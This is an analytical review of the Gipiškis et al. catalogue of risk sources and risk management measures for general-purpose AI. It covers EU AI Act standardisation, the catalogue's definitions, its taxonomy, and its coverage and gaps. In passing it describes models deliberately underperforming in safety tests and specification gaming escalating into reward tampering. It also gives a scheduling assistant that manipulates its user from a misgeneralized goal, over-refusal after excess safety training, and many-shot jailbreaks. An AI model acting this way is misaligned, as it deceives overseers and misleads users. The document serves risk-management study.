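# The Gipiškis et al. catalogue of risk sources and risk management measures for general-purpose AI

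## Why the catalogue was written

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* is a long list of things that can make general-purpose AI dangerous and of measures that can reduce the danger. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks; large language models are the best-known kind. Rokas Gipiškis, Ayrton San Joaquin, Ze Shen Chin, Adrian Regenfuß, Ariel Gil and Koen Holtman wrote the paper at the AI Standards Lab, a group that turns AI safety research into text for technical standards. They released it in October 2024 and a second version on 15 November.

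Gipiškis et al. wrote the entries for other people to copy into official documents, mainly those that would implement the EU's AI Act. They put the catalogue in the public domain so that anyone could do this. There is demand for such text because EU product law leaves much of the engineering to people outside the legislature.

### What the AI Act leaves to standards

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest requirements for products apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in medical devices or education. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to manage risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and Article 8 requires them to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act does not specify how to measure the remaining risk or to whom it must be acceptable. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in an online guide last updated in July 2025,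 describe this as a deliberate division of labour in which the legislator sets the outcome and technical experts write the methods, which they can later revise without amending the law.

Gipiškis and colleagues take their definition of "state of the art" from the Commission's request for AI standards, where it means a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings, that practitioners accept as good practice. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it does not necessarily include the latest research. Much of the relevant work in AI safety is a year or two old and exists only as papers, so somebody has to go through the literature and identify which findings are settled.

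The experts' methods reach companies through harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the law that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so that a public authority would have to show that the product breaks the law. Companies may instead interpret the Act for themselves, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

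Pouget and colleagues count six steps from request to citation:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover and a delivery date. The bodies may refuse, but they usually accept, even when they doubt the date.
2. Experts draft the text. For the AI Act they do so in JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and they may not reveal working drafts.
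3. In the "enquiry", national standards bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. The experts may then compromise, reject comments or drop a controversial passage, even if the standard ends up covering less than the Commission requested.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote. A "no" can send the text back for another round of drafting.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Only then does the presumption of conformity begin.

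Standards take a long time to write. The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025. In August 2024, two months before the catalogue appeared, the chair of JTC 21 told the media to expect them around eight months late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures adopted in October 2025, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having standards by the end of 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that a draft on quality management then failed to win enough support at the enquiry step and drew 1,288 comments. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has moved the main high-risk duties back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

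One reason for the delay is a shortage of people. Pouget and colleagues record a common complaint that unpaid committee work keeps out academics and civil society, and that the committees need more people to finish in reasonable time. Ready-made text partly addresses this complaint because it can shorten drafting, but it helps much less with the enquiry and the formal vote, where the problem is disagreement between countries.

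It also makes sense for the ready-made text to be a list, because numerical limits may not be available for AI. In food safety, experts can often agree on a limit, such as a maximum number of parts of lead per million, and someone who knows nothing about toxicology can then apply the test. Pouget and colleagues think JTC 21 is unlikely to find such limits for AI, because the products are too varied and none has decades of use behind it. They suggest that a standard could instead contain, among other things, checklists of the risks that a competent practitioner should know about. Holtman co-wrote both the guide and the catalogue, so this is not an independent endorsement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared AI standards with those of more established sectors. It found gaps in standards for assessing and mitigating risk, and treated general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 as a separate challenge.

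### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The catalogue of GPAI risks only loosely matches the standards that JTC 21 is writing, because the AI Act regulates high-risk systems and GPAI models separately.

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software runs on another company's language model. Under the EU AI Act, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so its product must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The company that trained the model is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model provider. Its duties are in a different chapter, and they are heavier if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

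The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the request of 2023, lists ten subjects for them, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity. Companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can instead use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that the Code details how to carry out the AI Act's GPAI obligations. The EU chose a code partly for speed. The think tank interface points out that standards bodies would traditionally have supplied this kind of guidance, but that they can take years, which the timetable for the GPAI rules did not allow. However, following the Code does not give a company the presumption of conformity, which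 the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards.

The division may not be permanent, because Article 40 of the AI Act (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) lets the Commission request standards for the GPAI duties too. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

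Gipiškis and colleagues describe their entries as self-contained pieces of text for direct insertion into "technical safety standards and codes of practice", both of which were still in preparation in October 2024. The paper uses terms from both settings. "Systemic risk" comes from the rules for GPAI models, while the definition of the state of the art comes from the standards request for high-risk systems. The catalogue clearly suited the Code, which covers the same subject. It had a narrower use in JTC 21's standards, where GPAI matters mainly as a component of another system, such as a language model inside recruitment software. Gipiškis and colleagues do say that some entries also apply to AI systems with a narrower purpose.

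### From standards work to a public paper

The Lab began in March 2023 as a pilot project on standards, led by Holtman at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people try out AI safety research in teams. By the end of that year, Holtman (2023), in *Open positions*, was advertising for two or three research analysts to distil safety research into contributions for JTC 21. According to the advertisement, the Lab was meant to connect AI safety researchers, who seldom write for regulators, with the governments and committees that were drawing up rules. Its contributions would be "risk checklists" setting out risk sources, harms and risk management measures. They would concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and would include catastrophic risks.

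The Lab's call for volunteers, *Research Volunteers*, asked only for some basic knowledge of AI and of safety or quality engineering. A newcomer could begin by reviewing drafts for two to five hours a week, then write a contribution summarising part of the literature, following a style guide. This is a sensible way to produce a lot of text with few people, but the quality depends heavily on the guide and on whoever checks the result. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a $200,000 grant to the Lab for work on AI standards and risk management frameworks, made on the recommendation of the funder Open Philanthropy.

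A similar list was taking shape inside JTC 21. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which covers the committee's work, reported in May that the working group responsible for risk management had met in Berlin on 8 April and was close to agreeing on a table of contents for its standard. Some requirements would come from Article 9 of the Act and others from the state of the art that Article 8 mentions. An annex, provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue", would describe that state of the art by listing AI risk sources, the harms they might cause and possible measures. The group was already drawing on PLOT4ai, a library of AI threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá.

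According to the same issue, Holtman had prepared a style guide for contributions to the annex. JTC 21's members could share it freely with experts outside the committee, who would draft entries and pass them back through a member. Working drafts are confidential, so the guide let outsiders learn the standard's style without seeing the standard. The closed drafting remains contentious. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed how openly the standards bodies do this work.

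The planned annex and the published catalogue clearly resemble each other, and Holtman contributed to both, but this does not establish that the paper is the annex or a draft of it. ETUC named PLOT4ai as a source for the annex and did not mention a catalogue from the Lab. The annex belonged to a standard for high-risk systems, whereas the paper covers GPAI and its authors describe it as neutral towards any particular regulation. The more cautious reading is that the Lab took a format it had developed for one committee and used it to write something for a wider public.

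### Aims and predecessors

Gipiškis and colleagues ask what sources of risk, in the short and long term, arise from developing and deploying GPAI models or systems. They also ask what established or experimental methods exist for managing the systemic risks of GPAI systems at various points in the supply chain. Their intended readers are researchers, policymakers, regulators, safety engineers, and experts in standards and risk management.

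The paper describes safety engineering as a loop in which the evaluation of a product's risks guides the choice of measures, and which continues after the product is on the market. Early in the loop, engineers must identify risk sources, and the great danger is overlooking one. Using the catalogue as a checklist makes this less likely, but the six authors warn that neither their list nor anything derived from it is exhaustive. They leave the ranking of risks to the reader, since the likelihood and severity of each depend on the case. They also do not try to settle when the remaining risk is acceptable, because they regard that as partly a moral judgment that a company's safety team or management should not make without finding out what society accepts.

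Lists of AI risks already existed in 2024. Gipiškis and colleagues consider the closest to their catalogue to be MIT's AI Risk Repository, a large directory that sorts risks by cause and domain. The repository's "risks" roughly correspond to the catalogue's "risk sources". The two main differences they identify are that the catalogue also includes risk management measures and that its licence lets people copy the text directly into a standard. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, pairs attack techniques with mitigations, but it covers only cybersecurity and AI security, while the catalogue also covers topics such as bias, flawed evaluations and energy use.

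The paper's abstract describes the work as, to the six authors' knowledge, the first of its kind. That claim is limited to extensive documentation of both risk sources and measures that is descriptive, self-contained and tied to no regulatory framework. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had published a risk management profile for general-purpose AI in 2023, and Holtman's recruitment post named it as material that the Lab planned to convert. The novelty is therefore mostly in how the catalogue presents its material, which may be the useful part for a committee short of drafters.

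Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately left out most measures that apply to GPAI but are already described in international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Someone who used the catalogue alone would therefore miss some of the most ordinary precautions.

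## How the catalogue defines and words its entries

Gipiškis and colleagues took most of their key terms from the AI Act and international standards, because a committee can copy a passage only if the passage uses terms the way the committee does.

| Term | Meaning in the catalogue | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm | AI Act |
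| Harm | A negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, on ethical concerns in system design |
| Risk source | An element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk | ISO 31000, on risk management in any organisation |
| Risk management measure | A step designed to lower risk, by identifying, preventing or mitigating risk sources or risks | The AI Act uses the term in Article 9 but does not define it |

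On a poster about the catalogue, the same authors define a measure more strictly, as something that actually reduces risk when applied in its proper context. The table's definition suits the list better, because the list includes measures whose effect nobody had established by 2024.

A risk source comes earlier in the chain of causes than a harm. Suppose a firm's software for ranking job applicants runs on a model whose outputs are more biased than its training data. The catalogue calls this "unintentional bias amplification" and lists it as a risk source. The harm occurs when qualified people lose out on jobs, and the risk depends on how likely that is and how badly it affects them. The distinction is useful to engineers because they can often remove a source before anyone is harmed.

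The catalogue takes its definition of "risk source" from the ISO 31000 tradition and its definition of "risk" from the safety tradition, and the two do not quite fit together. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 count only harm, and so does the AI Act. The mismatch causes little trouble in practice, because under the narrower meaning of risk, a risk source is anything that can lead to harm.

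Some standards call a risk source a "hazard". Ze Shen Chin, who co-wrote the catalogue, later used both terms in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Chin defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and keeps "risk source" for the broader ISO idea, but concedes that the line between them is partly subjective. The catalogue uses only "risk source", which avoids having to draw that line, but the term then covers very different things, from a model's ability to help build weapons to missing documentation for a dataset.

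The catalogue does not always separate risk sources from harms either. It lists "Damage to critical infrastructure" as a risk source, although it defines damage to property as a harm. Some of these cases are defensible, since one harm often leads to another (a power cut may endanger hospital patients), but a committee that wants a clean separation would have to sort them again.

### When a measure becomes a risk source

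An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. The catalogue's example is a stop sign with a sticker on it, which a self-driving car's software may misread as a signal to accelerate. This is a risk source because nobody has been harmed yet, but the car may now drive into a busy junction.

One measure against such attacks, which the catalogue marks as experimental, is a robustness certificate. This is a proof that a model will withstand a certain kind of attack up to a certain strength. For a model *f* that classifies images, and a particular image *x*, a typical certificate has this form:

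*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖₂ ≤ *r*

The expression ‖*x′* − *x*‖₂ is the distance between the two images, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If this distance is at most *r*, the certified radius, the attacker cannot change the classification. There is no guarantee beyond *r*, and the sticker on the stop sign could well lie beyond it because it changes one part of the picture a great deal. According to the entry, the available methods also cover only changes to pixels, under particular ways of measuring distance. This is a serious limitation in a catalogue of general-purpose AI, where many attacks consist of text.

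The next entry lists the certificates themselves as a risk source. An attacker who knows the radius *r* can skip changes inside it and concentrate on slightly larger ones. The certificate still holds for the smaller changes, but it makes the attacker's search more efficient.

The catalogue lists adversarial training as a risk management measure. The developer generates hostile inputs and trains the model to answer them correctly. If the training goes on too long, the model's robustness on new data can decline, and the catalogue lists this "robust overfitting" as a risk source.

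The same technique can be a risk source or a measure, depending on its role in a particular chain of events. This is awkward for a list of self-contained entries, because someone who copied the entry on certificates into a standard without the next entry would leave out the measure's known weakness.

### What an entry says and what it leaves to others

Each entry has a type, a title and a description. The type is either "risk source" or "risk management measure", and some measures carry the extra label "experimental". The description is usually a paragraph or two, often with an example. The entry "Restrict web access during AI training", for instance, describes letting a system read web pages without sending anything, or confining it to a local network. The stated purpose is to stop the system from overloading other people's websites or posting harmful content before it has learned not to.

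The catalogue mistakenly classifies "Release strategy disagreement between developers" as a measure. The entry describes how one developer's unrestricted release can defeat the precautions of all the others, which is a risk source.

Entries in the catalogue generally explain what a measure is without specifying when to use it. The entry on web access, for example, does not instruct developers to restrict it. Most entries use the verb "can", which indicates a possibility in the drafting conventions of the international standards bodies, while "should" indicates a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. A committee can therefore take the description and decide for itself how binding to make it.

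Gipiškis and colleagues adopted the rule for two reasons. They wanted the text to be neutral towards every regulatory framework, and an instruction would have tied it to one. They also think the right measures depend on the provider. For example, a small company whose model poses no systemic risk may gain too little safety from hiring outside experts to justify the cost. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead offer developers practices and controls that build on two existing frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. A company looking for a procedure will probably find that more useful, but a committee writing its own may prefer the catalogue's bare descriptions.

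Even the entries do not always follow the rule. The entry on pop-up warnings in chatbots says they are best used where the information is worth the interruption, and the entry on redundant systems says that an aircraft with AI in its landing gear "must" have a mechanical or hydraulic backup. These lapses are minor and could easily be edited out.

Appendix C, on autonomous AI systems, departs much further from the rule. It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without human supervision. Gipiškis and colleagues judge that measures for such systems are lacking, so they advise providers and users not to build autonomous systems from general-purpose models unless they can verify that adequate supervision and control are in place. They also recommend that providers discourage customers from building highly autonomous systems on their models,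 or even forbid it.

This is a strong recommendation, and it ran counter to what developers were already building in 2024, such as Auto-GPT, Devin and Sakana AI's AI Scientist, all of which the appendix names. It is also hard to apply, because "highly autonomous" has no clear threshold. The appendix ranks autonomy on six levels, from a system that always gives the same output for the same input to one that can modify or copy itself. But the top four levels all depend on a supervisor being able to observe how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs. An agent built on a large language model generally does not meet that condition, so it does not fit properly on any of those four.

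Appendix C is outside the catalogue proper, so it does not make the entries prescriptive. The paper's licensing follows almost the same boundary. Sections 3 to 10, which cover safety engineering and contain all the entries, are under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives copyright as far as the law allows. A committee can copy or rewrite these sections without naming anyone, which is useful for a standard that cannot credit the author of every paragraph. The rest of the paper, including the definitions in Section 2 and all the appendices, is under CC BY, which also permits copying and adaptation but requires credit.

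### The state of the art and the experimental label

Article 8 of the AI Act refers to the state of the art, so it matters which catalogue entries belong to it. Gipiškis and colleagues count knowledge of every listed risk source as part of the state of the art. They are more selective about measures, and label those still at the research stage as experimental.

The Commission's definition, with its test of consolidated findings and accepted good practice, supports the second half of this claim. A robustness certificate that works only for small changes to pixels clearly does not meet that test.

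The first half is harder to justify in the same way, because the definition sets no lower standard for knowledge of dangers. Some of the risk sources had little evidence behind them in 2024. The entry on "specification gaming" that develops into "reward tampering", in which a system goes from exploiting loopholes in its task to altering its own reward, has only one reference, from that year. Another entry describes how a model may deliberately underperform in safety tests, and its precedent is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which did not involve AI. Both concerns were reasonable, but neither was an established finding.

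There is still a good practical argument for treating the two lists differently. Considering a danger that turns out not to exist takes a provider little effort, while relying on a safeguard that does not work can be disastrous. One could also argue that practitioners accept checking suspected dangers as good practice, even when the evidence for a particular danger is thin. On balance, the different treatment seems justified as a precaution, but the Commission's definition does not require it. A regulator that took the claim literally could fault a company for not knowing about a danger that only a handful of researchers had studied. An "experimental" label for risk sources would have avoided this.

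The catalogue also applies its label for measures unevenly. One entry describes a dashboard that would show users how a model represents the world and what strategies it is pursuing. The entry has no label, even though reliably extracting this information from a model's internals was an open research problem. "Tracking benchmark leakage" (monitoring and documenting whether test questions have ended up in training data) has the label, although it sounds like ordinary record-keeping. A committee should therefore not use the label as its only filter.

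### Where the lists fit in safety engineering

Gipiškis and colleagues set out the safety engineering loop in Section 3 of the paper, and on their poster they sum up risk management as identifying risk sources and applying measures, again and again, until the risks are acceptable. The five stages that Ziosi and colleagues distinguish, in a paper that shares four authors with the catalogue, make it easier to see where the lists help:

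1. **Planning.** The company sets out what the product is for, who might use or misuse it, and how much risk would be acceptable. The lists help little here.
2. **Identification.** Engineers look for everything that could lead to harm. This is the main use of the list of risk sources.
3. **Analysis.** They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Many of the catalogue's measures belong here, such as red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and the Delphi technique, which collects expert estimates over several anonymous rounds.
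4. **Evaluation.** The company compares the results with its criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. **Mitigation.** If it is not, engineers choose measures that reduce it, and then go back to see what risk remains and whether the changes have introduced new sources.

The example of robustness certificates shows why the last step has to lead back to the earlier ones.

A team using the catalogue as a checklist would check whether each risk source could arise in its product, then look among the measures for a response. This can encourage false confidence, because a team that has worked through a long list may feel that it has finished. Gipiškis and colleagues regard a provider wrongly concluding that it has dealt with a risk as one of the greatest challenges in risk assessment. They warn in particular that failing to find problems through red teaming does not prove a model is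 safe.

Gipiškis et al. call judging whether a risk is acceptable the hardest step. It raises a problem of measurement as well as a moral question. The catalogue includes the risk matrix, which scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. In the catalogue's example, likelihood 1 means a chance below 1% and likelihood 5 a chance above 90%, while severity 1 is a mild inconvenience and severity 5 is a death or a loss of more than $10 million. A nearly certain inconvenience (5 × 1) and a small chance of a death (1 × 5) therefore both score 5, though few people would consider them equal. The matrix also puts a chance of one in 200 in the same band as one in a billion.

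Older industries set much finer limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10<sup>−4</sup> per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10<sup>−6</sup> is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require a company to add certain protections once its model can do a certain thing. These thresholds show that harm is possible but do not give its probability. Some developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available, including competitors' models. Total risk can then rise steadily even though each increase looks small.

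### Sorting harms and risk sources

Gipiškis and colleagues group the catalogue's entries under thematic headings, which they do not present as a complete classification. In Appendix D they propose a more systematic classification, partly in response to MIT's AI Risk Repository, which classifies risks by cause and by domain. They object that some of the domains are themselves causes. For example, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" is a reason why harm might happen, whereas other domains are kinds of harm.

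Appendix D therefore separates the two. Its taxonomy of harms begins by dividing direct harms, which result from what an AI system produces or does, from negative externalities, such as the environmental cost of making and running the hardware. Direct harms fall into four groups:

- system and operational harms, such as failures in financial markets or infrastructure
- content safety harms, where the output itself is dangerous or abusive
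- societal harms, such as fraud and political manipulation
- legal and rights-related harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy

The catalogue separates harms from their causes better than the repository does, but still incompletely. It lists autonomous weapons and automated decision-making among the operational harms, although both are causes of harm.

For risk sources, the appendix offers five dimensions, and a source has a place on each of them:

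| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional or partially intentional |
| Entity | Human, AI or a combination |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure or system failure |
| Technical attributes | AI capability or AI inadequacy |
| Stage of emergence | Before or after deployment |

Intent, entity and stage closely resemble the repository's causal categories, so the other two dimensions are the main additions. The values within each dimension are meant to be mutually exclusive, but the catalogue acknowledges that they sometimes overlap. For example, when a model invents a falsehood, this can be described as a capability for fiction or an inability to tell the truth.

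The failure dynamics dimension describes accidents that an inspection of the parts would miss. It comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which complex systems fail without any single broken component or careless operator to blame. In the Flash Crash of 2010, the American stock market briefly fell sharply, partly because several trading algorithms reacted to one another. The risk came from their combination, so an engineer who tested each algorithm separately would have found it working as intended. The definition of a risk source covers such cases with the words "alone or in combination", and the catalogue has an entry on financial firms that use similar models and so react to the market in the same way.

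Chin later expanded the scheme to seven dimensions and linked each to possible measures. Failure dynamics became "linearity". Chin suggests traditional risk management techniques for harms that follow a straight path from cause to effect, and methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the parts of a system control and affect each other, for the rest. Chin also dropped the stage of emergence and added dimensions for whether several AI agents are involved, whether harm spreads to outsiders, and whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

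Gipiškis and colleagues see no obviously best way to arrange a long list of risk sources, and believe that its completeness matters more than its organisation. This is mostly right for a checklist, because omitting a danger is worse than listing it under an odd heading. But organisation can also help reveal what is missing. If a drafter sorted the entries by these dimensions and found hardly any system failures that emerge after deployment, they would know where to look for more.

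## What the catalogue contains and what it leaves out

The catalogue contains 109 risk sources but only 83 risk management measures. Gipiškis and colleagues print no totals, so these figures come from counting their entry headings, using the label they gave each entry.

| Part of the catalogue | Risk sources | Measures | Experimental measures (included in the previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | 16 | 11 | 3 |
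| Model evaluations | 26 | 27 | 6 |
| Attacks and failure modes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Deployment | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Impacts of AI | 38 | 9 | 1 |
| **Total** | **109** | **83** | **15** |

Moving the mislabelled entry on "Release strategy disagreement between developers" to the risk sources would bring the totals to 110 risk sources and 82 risk management measures. These numbers are only a rough guide to coverage because some entries overlap a lot. Disinformation, for example, has separate entries for mass production, personalised messages, political influence campaigns and the resulting loss of public trust.

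### From training data to social effects

The development part covers the stages from data collection to fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data can make it give more harmful answers. This is easy to miss because the company doing the fine-tuning is often a customer of the developer and has no reason to suspect its own data. Too much safety training makes a model refuse safe requests that resemble dangerous ones.

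Many of the evaluation entries are about the people and models that do the checking. Some outputs are too hard for a human to grade. The quality of a quarterly business plan, for instance, becomes clear only after the quarter ends, and a grader who rewards plausible but bad plans trains the model to write more of them. A second model can grade the outputs instead, but models tend to favour their own output. Outside auditors may have ties to the developer, so one measure is to give early access to auditors the developer did not choose.

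The attacks part covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safety training. In "many-shot" jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, and this becomes a bigger problem as models accept longer inputs. Other entries in this part involve no attacker. For example, changing the spacing or capital letters in a prompt can noticeably change a model's performance, which also makes test results harder to compare.

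The agency part covers systems that pursue an objective by acting on their surroundings. Its clearest example is an imaginary scheduling assistant that learned, before Covid-19, that its user always met people in restaurants. When the user asks for an online meeting during the pandemic, the assistant tries to persuade them that the restaurant is safe. It is still good at scheduling, but it has learned the wrong goal ("goal misgeneralization"). Testing may not reveal this, because the right goal and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change.

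Much of the deployment part comes from older industries. Engineers often make the fasteners in a critical structure at least four times as strong as they need to be, and the entry on a "margin of safety" applies the idea to AI. A developer would use component tasks or easier substitutes to show that its model is still well short of dangerous capabilities. The analogy is loose because dangerous capabilities, unlike strength, generally have no unit of measurement. The only risk source in this part concerns open models, which the developer can no longer withdraw once their weights (the numbers that training produces) are public.

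The cybersecurity measures mainly aim to protect the model's weights. One of the more inventive is to build data centres with physically slow outgoing connections. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days, which gives the owner time to notice a theft. The limit has to apply to every outgoing connection wherever the weights are stored.

The impacts part has the most risk sources and is the most varied, with entries on power grids, financial markets, bias, privacy and energy use. Some of its risk sources can still have effects after people stop using a model. For example, people who have worked with a biased model may keep showing its bias in their own decisions.

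### Dangers without remedies

The catalogue lists no measures alongside the 12 risk sources in its part on attacks, the 14 under "Societal Impacts", or those in the shorter lists on finance, cyberattacks and weapons. The part on risk assessment lists 11 measures but no risk sources.

This is partly because of how the catalogue groups its entries. Among the measures against jailbreaks, adversarial training is listed under development, red teaming under evaluation, and input and output filtering under cybersecurity. Watermarks, which help people recognise deepfakes, are under deployment. But the catalogue has no cross-references, so someone who looks up deepfakes has to know already that watermarks exist. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that some entries belong in several categories, and they intend the headings to help readers search, but the headings do not help much when a reader starts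 from a risk and wants to find measures against it.

The catalogue also has some real gaps. No entry explains how to make models less alike when financial firms all use similar ones, or what a market supervisor could do about it. Terms of use and restricted access are also weak protection against surveillance when the institution doing the surveillance runs the system itself. These gaps probably exist because Gipiškis and colleagues wrote the measures from the viewpoint of a provider's safety engineers. Many remedies for social harms depend on legislators, courts or schools, so a catalogue written from that viewpoint will tend to miss them.

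The catalogue describes in detail how benchmarks, audits and interpretability tools can mislead, but under risk assessment it lists no such weaknesses for expert panels or risk matrices. This omission could give a committee the impression that these older methods are more reliable, although nobody has tested them much on AI.

Gipiškis and colleagues report on their poster a general lack of measures for risk sources in evaluation, even though evaluation has 27 measures, more than any other part of the catalogue. Many of the 27 are ways to evaluate a model, such as benchmarking and red teaming, and do not fix an evaluation that has gone wrong. They also describe many measures as immature or expensive.

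### An example: benchmark contamination

The catalogue is at its best on benchmark contamination, where it has both a detailed list of causes and a set of matching measures. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers compare models. Like an exam, it stops working if the candidate has already seen the paper. Six entries describe how this can happen:

- **Benchmark leakage**, the general case, where the training data include material from the test, often questions with their answers.
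- **Raw data contamination**, where the model has seen the unlabelled texts from which the benchmark was built.
- **Annotation contamination**, where it has seen the labels. Together with the raw test data, this gives away the whole test.
- **Guideline contamination**, where it has seen the instructions for the people who made or labelled the dataset, which may include worked examples.
- **Cross-lingual contamination**, where it has seen a translation.
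- **Post-deployment contamination**, where users type test questions into a released model and the provider later trains on those conversations.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot answers medical questions safely. It tests the model on a public benchmark of 1,000 questions and will release it if it gets at least 80% right. The company doesn't know that the training data includes a web page with translations of 400 of the questions and their answers. The model gets those 400 right from memory and 70% of the other 600, which is 420, so it scores 82% and the company releases it. If all the questions had been new to the model, it would have scored 70% and failed.

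More generally, if a fraction *c* of the test has leaked and the model gets every leaked question right, a true success rate of *p* produces a score of

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

The leak makes the model look safer than it is, because a high score on this test counts as safe. If the same leak affected a test for dangerous capabilities, the model would look more dangerous than it is.

The catalogue's measures could have helped, though each has a weakness:

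1. **Canary strings.** The benchmark's creators put a unique string of characters in every document, and developers search their training data for it and delete whatever contains it. This fails if the person who translated the questions left the string out.
2. **Overlap analysis.** The developer compares the training data with the benchmark and removes or reports any matches. A simple comparison of the wording would miss a translation. If the company did find the 400 questions, it could correct the score by rearranging the formula: (0.82 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The entry on reporting decontamination makes a similar point, that overlap statistics let experts reweigh a model's results.
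3. **Restricted access.** The creators keep the questions on their own server, so that nobody can download or repost them. But a tester still has to put the questions to the model, and if the provider stores them and trains on them, they have leaked anyway.

A careful company would combine these measures and put more trust in questions written after the model's training ended. The catalogue also includes benchmarks that people keep updating with new material.

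False negatives of this kind are the main worry about risk assessment in the paper's discussion section. They can also occur without contamination. Gipiškis and colleagues cite an analysis in which models' scores on safety benchmarks rose substantially with their general ability, so a provider could present a more capable model as a safer one.

### Cost and small providers

The discussion section also covers financial pressure on safety work. A red-teaming exercise can take hundreds of hours from several outside experts, plus staff time to organise it and act on the findings, which may delay the launch. Managers will therefore be tempted to move people from safety to product work. At worst, according to Gipiškis and colleagues, this becomes "safetywashing", where a company puts the appearance of safety ahead of managing risk, similar to greenwashing. They advise providers to have a procedure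 for deciding whether to stop a release when a model fails basic risk assessments, even if stopping it goes against other interests.

Gipiškis et al. recommend flexible rules and outside help for small companies. A public institution could host a suite of safety tests that anyone could use for free. This is a good idea, but the institution would have to keep the test questions private, or they would soon leak into training data.

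Their example of flexibility is less convincing. They imagine one small provider that strictly controls who may use its model, and another that releases everything openly but severely restricts the model's dangerous capabilities. Yet the catalogue says bad actors can fine-tune open models for harmful purposes at a small fraction of the original training cost, and it labels safeguards that resist such tampering as experimental. The second strategy might work if the developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model, but it is much riskier if the model has merely learned to refuse.

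### How the entries were chosen

Gipiškis and colleagues cite well over 200 sources but report no databases, search terms or criteria for including a finding, so nobody can repeat the search or tell whether an omission was deliberate. Coverage seems to have depended partly on which surveys were readily available. Eight of the 11 risk assessment measures cite the same source, and all three entries on finance cite one 2024 paper from the Bank for International Settlements.

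Gipiškis et al. say the catalogue is a starting point for finding more risk sources and is not exhaustive. That is fair for a checklist, but it is hard to reconcile with their view that completeness matters more than organisation. Their taxonomy of harms includes conflict between countries over AI power and the exploitation of workers who make AI hardware, but the catalogue has no entry for either. It also has no entry for large-scale job losses.

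The catalogue does not rank its entries, so the energy consumption of large models appears in the same format as help with making weapons. Leaving the ranking to users is reasonable for a large company with a risk team, but less helpful for the small providers that Gipiškis et al. are concerned about. These providers learn that some measures may not be worth the cost, but not which to try first.

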